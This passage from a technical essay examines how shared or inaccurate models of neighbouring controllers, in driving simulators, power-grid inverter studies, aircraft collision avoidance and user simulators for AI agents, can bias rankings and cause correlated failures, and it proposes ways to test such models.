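where d is its distance from the tested car, v its relative speed and Δθ the difference in their headings. The w's are weights, and d₀ sets how quickly distance reduces the score. The cars with the highest scores use the network, and the rest repeat their recordings. A car crossing the tested car's path gets the most points for heading. A car following close behind at the same speed gets points only for distance, so whether it can brake for the tested car depends on the weights and on who else is nearby.

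The table gives nuPlan's overall score with IDM traffic, then with the new traffic, for a random set of scenes and a hard one.

| Planner | Random scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 / 90.6 | 75.2 / 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 / 70.8 | 62.3 / 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83.2 / 88.5 | 68.8 / 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 78.9 / 85.0 | 60.3 / 73.4 |
| RasterModel (imitation) | 68.6 / 66.3 | 52.4 / 51.1 |
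| Recorded human course | 75.9 / 94.3 | 68.8 / 85.9 |

As with the wave-smoothing controllers, changing the neighbor model reverses the ranking on the hard scenes. PDM-Closed, which plans with the IDM, drops from well ahead of Diffusion Planner and PlanTF to well behind both. A shared model can therefore mislead developers who use it to decide which design to keep, even if they never train with it.

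Peng, Yao and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simple IDM traffic and that learned planners handle interaction better. Their results are less uniform. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, still has the highest score on the random scenes, and RasterModel, a learned planner, does slightly worse with the new traffic on both sets of scenes. The ranking on the hard scenes also depends on the measure. Diffusion Planner avoids major failures, such as serious collisions or leaving the road, in 84.2% of the hard scenes, PDM-Closed in 80.9% and PlanTF in 79.4%.

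The hard set isn't neutral either. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that its creators ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 on which it did worst. That selection puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage to every other planner in any traffic, so it doesn't explain why PDM-Closed lost another eight points when only the traffic changed. If anything, a planner's score on scenes chosen for its bad results should rise when conditions change, because some of those results were due to bad luck.

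### Closer to reality, or only different?

The best evidence that the new traffic is more realistic is that the recorded human course scores higher on the hard scenes, rising from 68.8 to 85.9. Realistic neighbors should let that course succeed in almost every scene. But log replay would also pass this test, so passing it is little evidence of how neighbors respond when the tested car drives differently from the recorded human.

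The realism measurements have the same limit, because they show only that the new cars resemble recorded drivers more closely than IDM cars do on several statistics. Diffusion Planner drove the tested car in all of them, so nobody measured how realistic the neighbors are around PDM-Closed, which drives differently.

The imitation planners might also have an unfair advantage. They and the new traffic both learned from recorded driving, so the planners may do well partly because their neighbors resemble the drivers they were trained to copy. That advantage is deserved if the neighbors are realistic, but if the traffic model and the planners misrepresent human drivers in the same way, the benchmark has replaced one shared error with another. The increase for the human course makes realistic neighbors the more likely explanation for ordinary driving, but there is little evidence for either explanation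 for unusual maneuvers.

Some gaps remain whichever traffic model a team uses. Karnchanachari and colleagues excluded heavy rain and night driving from nuPlan because these conditions would have made their automatic labels less accurate. Every planner trained only on nuPlan therefore lacks examples of drivers who brake late because the road is dark.

These results show that a shared traffic model can bias a ranking, but not that planners fail on the same scenes. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF have major failures in 19.1%, 15.8% and 20.6% of cases. If these failures were independent, all three planners would fail in about 0.6% of scenes, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 15.8%. Publishing each planner's result for every scene, as well as the average, could settle this with little extra work.

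### Inverter models in North American grid studies

Power grids offer evidence from real equipment. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters. When a short circuit briefly lowers the voltage, an inverter should "ride through" (stay connected and help the grid recover). Its software decides when to switch to ride-through mode and when to disconnect. Planners simulate these decisions before they allow a new plant to connect, and the models of existing plants serve as neighbor models in those simulations.

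In its 2025 alert to the industry, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) analyzed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output. The reductions total nearly 15,000 megawatts, about two thirds of it since 2020. According to NERC, planning studies did not predict these major events.

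Plant owners usually describe their equipment by filling in the parameters of a generic model from a standard library or by submitting a model written by the manufacturer. Planners then combine the submissions into a model of the whole grid. For 150 plants, NERC compared the settings that owners reported as installed with the settings in their models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two sources agreed.

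| Setting | Two versions of the owner's model | Installed setting and owner's model file | Installed setting and grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency | 96% | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Low voltage that triggers ride-through mode | 93% | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage that triggers ride-through mode | 95% | 52% | 37% |

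The grid-wide model usually shows correctly whether a plant responds to frequency but gets the details wrong. For the low-voltage threshold, the owner's list of model parameters matches the owner's model file in 93% of cases, but the model file matches the reported equipment setting in only 38%. Comparing the two versions of the model would have reassured a planner, but they probably agree because one was copied from the other. These percentages count matches, so they don't show how large the differences are, and some may be harmless.

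NERC considers generic models sufficient for grid-wide studies and recommends equipment-specific models for detailed ones. A bigger problem than generic models is that owners often don't know their own settings. Several relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to answer the questions, so one consultant's mistake could appear in the models of many plants.

Weak checks add to the problem. In a presentation on inverter modeling, NERC reports hearing that model quality tests "are not supposed to check model accuracy". It warns that such tests favor models that look good but don't match the equipment. It also describes several cases in which the people responsible acknowledged a mismatch, which was sometimes deliberate.

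### Two disturbances near Odessa, Texas

In May 2021, a disturbance near Odessa caused solar farms to lose 1,112 megawatts. ERCOT (2022), which operates most of the Texas grid, reports that a second one in 2022 caused a loss of 1,709 megawatts at 14 sites. Equipment from one manufacturer accounted for 1,116 megawatts of that loss, or 65%, at six sites, and equipment from two other manufacturers accounted for the rest.

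This was partly a common failure, but the six sites did not all fail for the same reason. ERCOT attributes their losses to three kinds of protection, which responded to high current, high voltage or a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave. The manufacturer's 65% share of the losses might also reflect a large share of the market, since NERC found that five manufacturers supply 83% of the inverter capacity in its national survey. All the plants also experienced the same disturbance, which would have made some of them fail together even if they had nothing else in common.

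The protection against shifts in timing is the clearest shared cause. It is meant to protect people who repair local power lines, by switching off an inverter that has become separated from the main grid. The high-voltage grid does not require it, and the inverters don't need it for their own protection, but manufacturers have to include it for certification under UL 1741, a common product safety standard. As a result, many plants had the rule even though it was unsuitable for them. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or disabling the function.

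With a correct neighbor model, planners could have foreseen that many plants would disconnect at once in the Odessa events. The model would not have prevented the disconnections, since the inverters were following their installed settings. The events are therefore good evidence that wrong models can keep planners from seeing a failure shared by many plants, but weaker evidence that developers tune controllers to wrong models of their neighbors.

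In Texas, the events have since become smaller. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that every ride-through event in 2025 was below 500 megawatts. Individual wind turbines often tripped with various fault codes, including failures of backup power supplies and vibration sensors. This variety suggests more independent failures than in 2022, although the disturbances in 2025 may also have been milder. In some cases, incorrect frequency measurements during a fault made a plant's central controller interfere with its turbines or inverters. This problem could again affect many plants of the same design.

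The same concern now applies to equipment that consumes power. MRO, a regional reliability organization in the central United States and Canada, warns that data centers can also destabilize the grid by disconnecting unexpectedly.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Engineers evaluate such systems with encounter models, which generate millions of simulated near-collisions that statistically match recorded flights. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built influential encounter models from US radar data and used such models to develop ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Because an encounter model determines how often the other aircraft turns, climbs or changes speed, an error in the model can affect the estimated safety of every aircraft that carries the system.

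TCAS also assumes that both crews will obey it. Two equipped aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, which solves the problem of private conventions if both comply. Over Japan in January 2001, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had told them to climb. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the aircraft narrowly missed each other. In July 2002, two crews responded in the same conflicting way over Überlingen, Germany, and their aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Engineers later revised the software to reverse its instructions more reliably when one aircraft doesn't comply.

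Each incident involved only two aircraft, so neither is an example of many controllers failing at once. But every aircraft running that version of the software had the same weakness, and it led to a disaster in Europe after a near miss in Asia.

### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. If all the firms use the same algorithm, they can hire worse people overall, even when it judges applicants more accurately than any one firm's own staff. After the first firm hires, the second chooses from the remaining applicants using the same ranking, with the same mistakes. A separate assessment could correct some of them.

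*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) divides how often several models all fail the same person by how often this would happen if their errors were independent. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably increased this ratio. The same ratio would work for planners tested in shared traffic.

Two planners that crash in the same scene may have learned from the same inaccurate neighbor model, or the scene may just be difficult. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published tests of 27 programs that different programmers had written to the same specification. In a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. To separate the two explanations for planners, a researcher would have to train some with one neighbor model and some with another, then check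 whether planners that share a model fail together more often than planners that don't.

There is little direct evidence of several deployed learned controllers failing together because they trained with the same inaccurate model of a neighboring controller. None of these cases shows it, because the inverters and TCAS follow rules written by engineers, the hiring results concern decisions without physical feedback, and the planners in nuPlan-R drove only in simulation. The mechanism is simple enough that one should expect such failures, but these cases give no basis for estimating how often they occur.

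### The case for sharing

Developers can hardly compare their controllers without a common simulator, since one controller might outscore another only because its simulated neighbors were easier to handle. Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan partly because many research groups had used proprietary simulators and published too little for others to reproduce their results.

More people can also find the errors in a shared model, and one correction helps everyone who uses it. nuPlan-R could retest eight planners in new traffic because all eight already ran in the same software. With eight private simulators, the weakness of the IDM cars might have gone unnoticed in most of them.

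Finding a common error doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects it, though. Of the 14 solar sites that lost output near Odessa in 2022, nine had also lost output in 2021, and NERC's published report on the 2021 event had named eight of those nine, as ERCOT notes.

Whether sharing a simulator is worthwhile depends on how the damage grows with the number of controllers that fail together. Suppose sharing reduces each controller's failure rate from 2% to 1% but makes previously independent failures coincide. With three controllers, the average number of failures falls by half, while the chance that all three fail together rises from eight in a million to 1%. Sharing is clearly better for cars on separate roads, where each failure causes its own accident, but it could be much worse for power plants that back each other up.

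### Neighbors that developers have not seen

An evaluator can keep the benefits of a common simulator and still test for shared errors by letting developers train with some neighbor models and testing the finished controller with others that are kept private. nuPlan already has an evaluation server with a hidden set of scenes, but if the cars in those scenes follow the usual IDM, the test can't detect that a planner depends on the IDM. BehaviorBench comes closer with its eight kinds of traffic, although they are public.

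In the voltage example, an evaluator might connect a new controller to four neighbors instead of one, or to a neighbor that waits before it acts. The controller with a gain of 0.5 would do well in the public test and fail the hidden one if the four neighbors also had gains of 0.5. The hidden models also need to come from different sources, because two neural networks trained on the same recordings may share the same mistakes about drivers. The test becomes less useful over time, because a developer who can submit a controller many times will gradually tune it to the hidden neighbors. The evaluator then has to replace those neighbors, and scores from different years are no longer comparable.

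### Exchanging models of real controllers

Developers could avoid much of the guesswork if vendors gave one another models of their actual products. Grid authorities are moving in this direction. US rules already call for owners of new plants to provide both a standard model and a manufacturer's model, but only 7% of owners submit both, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date*. In February 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved five more standards for sharing data on inverter-based plants and validating their models (FERC, 2026). One of them covers validating the model of the whole system (Federal Register, 2026). Standards for the planning studies that use these models are still in preparation, according to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026).

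Confidentiality is an obstacle because a controller's code may be its vendor's main asset. Vendors can instead supply a compiled program that lets others simulate the neighboring controller without reading its code. The car industry has a standard format for this, the Functional Mock-up Interface, and inverter manufacturers often protect their detailed models in a similar way. But nobody outside the company can inspect such a program for errors, so someone has to compare it with the real product. The vendor also has to send a new version after each software update.

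Even a sealed program reveals how the controller behaves. A carmaker could run a competitor's model thousands of times to measure how closely its own car can cut in before the competitor's brakes. This risk would probably rule out sharing trading programs, because their behavior is what the owners need to keep secret. A neutral laboratory could hold all the models and report only test results, which would protect vendors better but give developers less to train with.

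Regulators can also limit what neighbors are allowed to do, which makes them easier to model. In July 2025, US regulators approved requirements for inverter-based plants to ride through disturbances (Federal Register, 2025). If plants comply, a planner needs to know less about each one's private settings. In the voltage example, a rule capping each controller's gain at 0.1 would keep any line with fewer than 20 active controllers stable, even if every developer had the wrong neighbor model. Correction would be slow on lines with few controllers, since two controllers at the limit leave 80% of a disturbance after each step. Developers relying on the rule would also share the assumption that a line has fewer than 20 active controllers, and with 20 at the limit, the voltage would oscillate forever.

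## Measuring whether a simulator gets interaction right

Someone has to check that a neighbor model responds correctly, whether a vendor supplies it or a developer builds it. The usual check compares simulated behavior with recordings, but a simulator can reproduce every recording and still respond wrongly when the learned controller does something new.

Suppose again that an old regulator (controller 1) with a gain of 0.2 shares the voltage line with a neighbor whose gain is 1.2. In a recording of the two, controller 1's input is always −0.2x and the neighbor's is −1.2x, six times as large. A developer could therefore fit the recording perfectly with a simulated neighbor that corrects the voltage, one that replays the recorded inputs, or one that multiplies controller 1's input by six. The table shows x after a disturbance of 1, calculated for three gains of controller 1.

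| Neighbor model | Gain 0.2 (as recorded) | Gain 0 | Gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the voltage (true) | 1, −0.4, 0.16 | 1, −0.2, 0.04 | 1, −1.2, 1.44 |
| Replays its inputs | 1, −0.4, 0.16 | 1, −0.2, 0.28 | 1, −1.2, 0.48 |
| Does six times what controller 1 does | 1, −0.4, 0.16 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −6, 36 |

All three models would score perfectly on any comparison with the recording. They behave differently only when controller 1 changes. *Interaction fidelity* is how closely simulated neighbors' responses to a controller's actions match real responses. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar requirement "counterfactual validity under intervention" and lists it among those that earlier surveys did not fully address.

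### The Waymo realism score

A popular measure of simulated traffic comes from a contest that Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, set up for the self-driving company Waymo. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic with up to 128 road users. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, and the organizers compare the results with what really happened, using nine quantities in three groups:

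- Kinematic: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- Interactive: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision.
- Map: distance to the road edge and leaving the road.

For each quantity, the organizers build a histogram from the 32 simulations and look up how probable it makes the recorded values. If p(y_t) is the probability of the value recorded at time t, the result over T time steps is

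$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t)\right).$$

The overall score is a weighted average of the nine results, in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

The histograms ignore when a value occurred, so a simulated car may brake a second later than the recorded one without penalty. Even a perfect copy therefore scores below 1. If a car drives at 10 m/s for half the scene and stands still for the other half, 32 copies of the recording give each speed a probability of only 0.5. Copying the recordings scored 0.722 overall, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645, compared with 0.287 for cars that kept a constant velocity and 0.155 for random motion. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 edition of the benchmark for SUMO, a simulator with rule-based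 drivers. Scores from different years may not be comparable.

Comparing distributions has two advantages. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers this score to nuPlan's because nuPlan mostly checks whether driving stays within fixed limits, which is a weak test of whether it looks human. The score also allows for the different things a driver might reasonably do. One model scored 11% higher when Montali and colleagues used it to simulate 32 different futures than when they repeated its most likely future 32 times.

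In principle, a simulator does not score higher for avoiding collisions that real drivers would have had. But the recordings contain few collisions, and *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) observes that the collision result usually improves as simulated cars collide less. One contest entry discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this could remove collisions caused by the tested vehicle and make it look safer than it is.

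The interactive group is a weaker test of interaction than its name suggests. On time to collision, random motion scored 0.734 and the copied recordings scored 0.881, so a simulator can get most of the score without any skill. This is probably because most vehicles are not about to hit anything at most moments, whatever the simulator does.

A more basic limitation is that the entrant's simulator also controls the tested vehicle. The contest rules require a separate policy for that vehicle so that a developer could later substitute another controller, but no substitution is made during scoring. The simulated neighbors are therefore scored only alongside a car that drives the way their own simulator predicts. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that it would be valuable to test with planners the entrant doesn't control. They also criticize replayed cars as far too aggressive once the tested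 vehicle leaves its recorded course, yet the maximum score is set by a copy of the recording, in which no vehicle reacts to anything.

### Cars that leave the recorded course

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took control of the tested vehicle away from the simulator. They started from nuPlan scenes and gave the vehicle a new path that conflicted with other traffic. To generate candidate paths, they ran Diffusion Planner 16 times per scene with extra randomness and no information about the intended route. They discarded paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, broke physical limits, hardly affected anyone or ran into slow or stationary vehicles. Human reviewers then kept at most one path per scene, and only if the other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision.

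This left 2,636 scenes, each simulated for eight seconds. The tested vehicle mainly changes its timing in 937 of them, shifts sideways in 900 and takes a different direction in 799. When the other cars replay their recorded motion, at least one collides with the tested vehicle in 83.5% of scenes. In 98.1%, the time to collision falls below half a second.

The main measure is the average number of vehicles per scene that are at fault in a collision with the tested vehicle. A neighbor is not at fault if it has stopped or if the tested vehicle hits it from behind. Zhang and colleagues tested six learned neighbor models under this reactive protocol and under a realism protocol like Waymo's, in which the simulator also controls the tested vehicle. MTR was designed to predict motion, and CTG and VBD are diffusion models. SMART, CATK and TrajTok build each path from short pieces of motion, much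 as a language model builds a sentence from words. The last column gives the share of time steps in the reactive test when a neighbor accelerated or braked harder than 6 m/s².

| Neighbor model | Average distance from recording | Collisions, realism protocol | Collisions, reactive protocol | Acceleration over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | – | – | 0.983 | 0.2% |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.6% |
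| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 | 10.9% |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 | 0.0% |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.0125 | 0.1419 | 9.7% |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.0095 | 0.1426 | 10.3% |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.0099 | 0.1407 | 3.2% |

All six react to some extent, since they collide much less than replayed cars. But SMART's collisions are eleven times as frequent under the reactive protocol as under the realism protocol. Zhang and colleagues attribute such increases to training on recordings, which contain no examples of the tested vehicle's new behavior. Part of the increase must also come from harder situations, because the reviewers chose the new paths to create conflicts, while under the realism protocol the simulator can steer both cars out of each other's way. Without results for human drivers in these scenes, we can't tell how much of SMART's 0.1419 a good driver would have avoided.

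CATK is SMART with additional training on its own simulated driving. This training improved its realism results, but its reactive result is slightly worse, at 0.1426 against SMART's 0.1419. The gap is about two collisions in 2,636 scenes, so the training probably did not change how well the cars react.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models do not necessarily react better, although realism and good reactions tend to go together. Across the six models, distance from the recording has a rank correlation of 0.6 with reactive collisions and 0.89 with the number of neighbors that come within half a second of hitting the tested vehicle. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a realism score may help rank models by how well they react, although it may be a poor predictor of how often they will fail.

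### Safe responses and realistic ones

ReactSim-Bench measures whether neighbors respond safely. It cannot measure whether they respond as people would, because the tested vehicle never drove the new paths on a real road, so there is no record of how other drivers would have reacted. Some would have braked late or refused to yield. A simulated driver who stops for everyone would get an excellent collision score, and a controller trained with such drivers could learn to force its way into any gap.

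SMART, CATK and TrajTok have almost the same number of collisions, but SMART and CATK exceed the acceleration limit about three times as often as TrajTok and about sixty times as often as recorded cars. The acceleration figures don't separate braking from speeding up. If many of these violations are braking, a controller could learn to rely on neighbors that stop faster than real drivers do.

The tested vehicle also follows a fixed new path while its neighbors react, the reverse of log replay. In one scene, it merges from a ramp earlier than in the recording, so the car behind should slow down. When TrajTok controls that car, it slows in time. Under CATK it slows too little and collides, and under CTG it continues almost as recorded. Because the merging car's path is fixed, the test cannot show whether it would respond to a slowing neighbor by speeding up, hesitating or braking too. The test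 therefore measures only how neighbors respond to the tested vehicle and cannot reveal oscillations between the two cars.

The realism and reactive tests can also favor opposite designs. Zhang and colleagues found that neighbors generally react better if they replan more than once a second, because they notice sooner what the tested vehicle is doing. In the Waymo contest, however, frequent replanning greatly lowered scores. One model scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and 0.338 at ten times a second.

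Errors that build up from one plan to the next are the likely cause. In *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a motion predictor to drive simulated cars around a roundabout, and the cars easily left the road or moved jerkily after a few steps. The remedies they tested include adding vehicle physics and averaging each new plan with the previous one, with a weight of 80% on the new plan. Averaging makes the motion smoother but weakens a driver's first response when another car brakes suddenly. A developer who adjusts such a setting only to improve realism could make the neighbors react more slowly.

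### Comparing models under feedback

Control engineers can compare two linear models by how they behave under feedback, using the *nu-gap metric*, which *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems* (2020) credits to Vinnicombe in 1993. Let P₁ and P₂ be the responses of two systems to an input that oscillates at a given frequency. For one input and one output, their distance at that frequency is

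$$\frac{|P_1 - P_2|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2|^2}}.$$

The nu-gap δ is the largest such distance over all frequencies, or 1 if the two systems fail a further condition on their unstable behavior. It is 0 for identical systems and never exceeds 1.

In the voltage example, suppose the simulated neighbor is idle while the real one has a gain of k₂. For gains up to 1.2, the nu-gap between the two effective plants is k₂/√(1 + k₂²). If k₂ is 0.02, a constant input of 1 eventually raises the real voltage by 50, while the simulated voltage rises without limit. The models look completely different in this test, but their nu-gap is only 0.02, and any reasonable controller corrects a deviation long before the difference matters.

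The metric comes with a guarantee. A controller's *stability margin* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much change in the system it can tolerate. *The new ν-metric induces the classical gap topology* (2010) states the relation as

$$b_{\text{real}} \ge b_{\text{sim}} - \delta,$$

so a controller that is stable in the simulator is also stable on the real system if δ is smaller than its simulated margin. With an idle neighbor, a controller with a gain of 1 has a margin of about 0.32. The guarantee therefore covers real neighbors with gains below one third, although the pair is actually stable for gains below 1. For a controller with a gain of 0.5, the margin is 0.45 and the guarantee extends to neighbors below 0.5, while the true limit is 1.5. The guarantee is cautious because it has to hold for every system within that distance, including worse ones than a simple neighbor.

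The nu-gap also depends on the control objectives. *Modelling for Robust Feedback Control of Fluid Flows* (2015) explains that engineers first weight both systems to reflect these objectives, so the same model can be good enough for one controller and not for another. The metric also cannot rank bad models. The *Descriptor System Tools (DSTOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) mentions the common criticism that many different systems have a distance of 1 from a given system.

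A developer also doesn't know the real effective plant, so has to estimate the nu-gap from measurements. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) addresses this problem. For drivers, the nu-gap is only useful for small changes around steady driving, where a linear model fits. It could compare how a simulated and a real following car respond to slight changes in speed, but not how two drivers decide who goes first.

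### Mixing partners from separate training runs

A developer can test for dependence on training partners without any real-world data. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *joint-policy correlation* for this purpose. They repeat the same two-player training several times with different random numbers, then pair every first player with every second player and measure the pair's average total reward over 100 episodes. If D is the average for pairs that trained together and O the average for mixed pairs, the proportional loss is

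$$R_- = \frac{D - O}{D}.$$

This measure reduces the cross-play table for two regulators to a single number. In the experiments, each agent sees part of a small grid world. In laser tag, an agent earns a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. In the gathering game, agents collect apples. In the pathfinding game, both agents earn a point when both reach their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | Mixed pairs | Loss |
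|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% |

The agents' training had differed only in the random numbers used, but in laser tag they lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their reward when paired with unfamiliar partners. The loss was greater on larger maps, where each agent sees a smaller part of the world. There was almost no loss in the other two games, presumably because the agents hardly needed to coordinate. A developer therefore has to measure the loss for each task.

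Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss with unfamiliar partners in laser tag to between 5.5% and 15% by training agents against mixtures of earlier policies. This training lowered reward with familiar partners by about 7% on the smallest and largest maps but raised it by 17% on the medium-sized map.

A large loss is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't show that the simulator is right. For example, when voltage regulators must share a single gain, every training run ends at 0.5, so there is no loss. But all of these regulators would be unstable with a real neighbor whose gain is 1.6.

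### Ranking controllers correctly

Developers often use a simulator to choose between controllers, and for that purpose it only has to put them in the right order. *Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

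A simulator can rank planners correctly even if their scores are badly wrong. Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners in eight kinds of traffic, and on random scenes the ranking was the same in all eight. On interactive scenes, it changed only when the traffic consisted of copies of the self-play planner. There, the self-play planner narrowly overtook the hybrid one, which gives a tau of 0.8 between that ranking and the other seven. Yet the self-play planner's collision rate changed greatly with the traffic. The ranking is probably stable because most of the planners have very different scores, whereas nuPlan-R's new traffic reversed the order of planners with closer scores. Neither comparison includes a ranking from real roads, so agreement between simulators could reflect a shared error.

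### Simulated users of AI agents

A closer comparison between simulated and real behavior comes from outside physical control. Companies use *user simulators*, language models that play the customer, to test AI agents that write code or create documents. A simulated user is a neighbor in much the same sense as a simulated driver, because its next message should depend on what the agent has just done.

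*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measures fidelity at three levels. The first is whether simulated users rank agents as real users do. The second is how closely simulated users as a population match real users in behavior, including message length and reactions to errors. The third is whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the real person it represents, which a language model checks.

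The measure of reactions to errors could also work for drivers. It calculates how much more often real users respond negatively after an agent's error than after other turns, and compares that difference with the same difference for simulated users. If real users complain after 60% of errors and 20% of other turns, while simulated users complain after 30% and 20%, the differences are 40 and 10 percentage points. The simulated response is only a quarter as strong, but the formula still gives a score of 85 out of 100, so a developer should look at the differences as well as the score.

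To test the measures, Zhou and colleagues damaged a simulator in ten known ways, such as instructing it to approve broken work, stop too early or favor one agent. Three earlier sets of measures detected six, five and six of the faults, and the new set detected all ten. The same team designed both the faults and the new measures, and counted one reliable drop on any measure as a detection, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Stopping too early even improved some population scores, because the undamaged simulator talked longer than real users and shorter conversations brought it closer to them.

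Zhou and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| User simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile, Sonnet 5 model | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile, Terra model | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile, Luna model | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

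The simulator with the most realistic population was not the best at ranking agents. SimulatorArena's ranking had a tau of 0.67 with the real-user ranking, compared with 0.44 for the Sonnet 5 version. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, SimulatorArena put 30 in the right order and the Sonnet 5 version 26. Across the six simulators, population scores barely correlate with ranking scores.

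The reference ranking came from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, but the same language model judged how satisfied both the real and simulated users were. If it misreads some reactions in both groups, the agreement could be too high.

Individual conversations with simulated users show how a plausible neighbor can hide a difference between controllers. A real user had asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the simulated user found a programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it, whereas the real user had only described what went wrong. A simulated driver that always makes room has a similar effect, because it does part of the tested controller's job.

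### A practical test sequence

These measures suggest an order for testing a neighbor model, from small, cheap experiments to expensive ones. The developer first perturbs the controller in the real system. For example, a test car could slow by 1 m/s at random moments while its sensors record the car behind. The timing has to be random because if the car slowed only when traffic ahead was dense, it would also record followers who braked for the traffic. Random timing has the same purpose as the excitation signal in system identification. The developer then makes the same changes in the simulator, starting from the same situations.

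The next step is to compare the size and delay of the neighbors' responses. Small responses take many trials to measure. If a follower's acceleration normally varies by 0.5 m/s², averaging 625 trials reduces the uncertainty to about 0.02 m/s². The developer should also check whether the response grows in proportion to the perturbation, since a neighbor may ignore small changes. Emergency braking is too dangerous to try at random on a public road, so evidence about strong responses has to come from a test track or recorded near-collisions.

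The delay in a neighbor's response deserves as much attention as the size of the response. In the voltage example, suppose a controller has a gain of 0.5 and its neighbor has a gain of 1.1. If the neighbor responds immediately, each step leaves 60% of the deviation. If it responds with the same strength one step later, the deviation oscillates and grows by about 5% per step. A developer who compared only the total response over several steps would miss this difference.

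After that, the developer closes the loop, letting the controller and its neighbors respond to each other for long enough that an oscillation could build up. This step is needed even when the single response is accurate, because near the stability limit a small error in the neighbor's gain can determine whether a disturbance fades or grows. In the real system, it is safest to start with a low gain and raise it gradually while watching how quickly disturbances fade. The test should also include as many neighbors as the controller will interact with, because their gains add up. The switching tests in West Murray were a version of this step.

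The last step is to check the simulator's ranking of controllers against field data that wasn't used to build it. This requires several controllers that interact differently with their neighbors, because a random ranking of three controllers matches the real one a sixth of the time, compared with once in 120 for five. The controllers also have to be tested under comparable conditions. Traffic on I-24 varied so much from day to day that if each controller were tested on a different day, the ranking could easily reflect differences in traffic rather than in the controllers. Switching between controllers at random within each day would reduce this problem, with enough time between switches for traffic to recover. A correct ranking still doesn't show that the best controller is safe. Developers also have to repeat the tests when the neighbors change.
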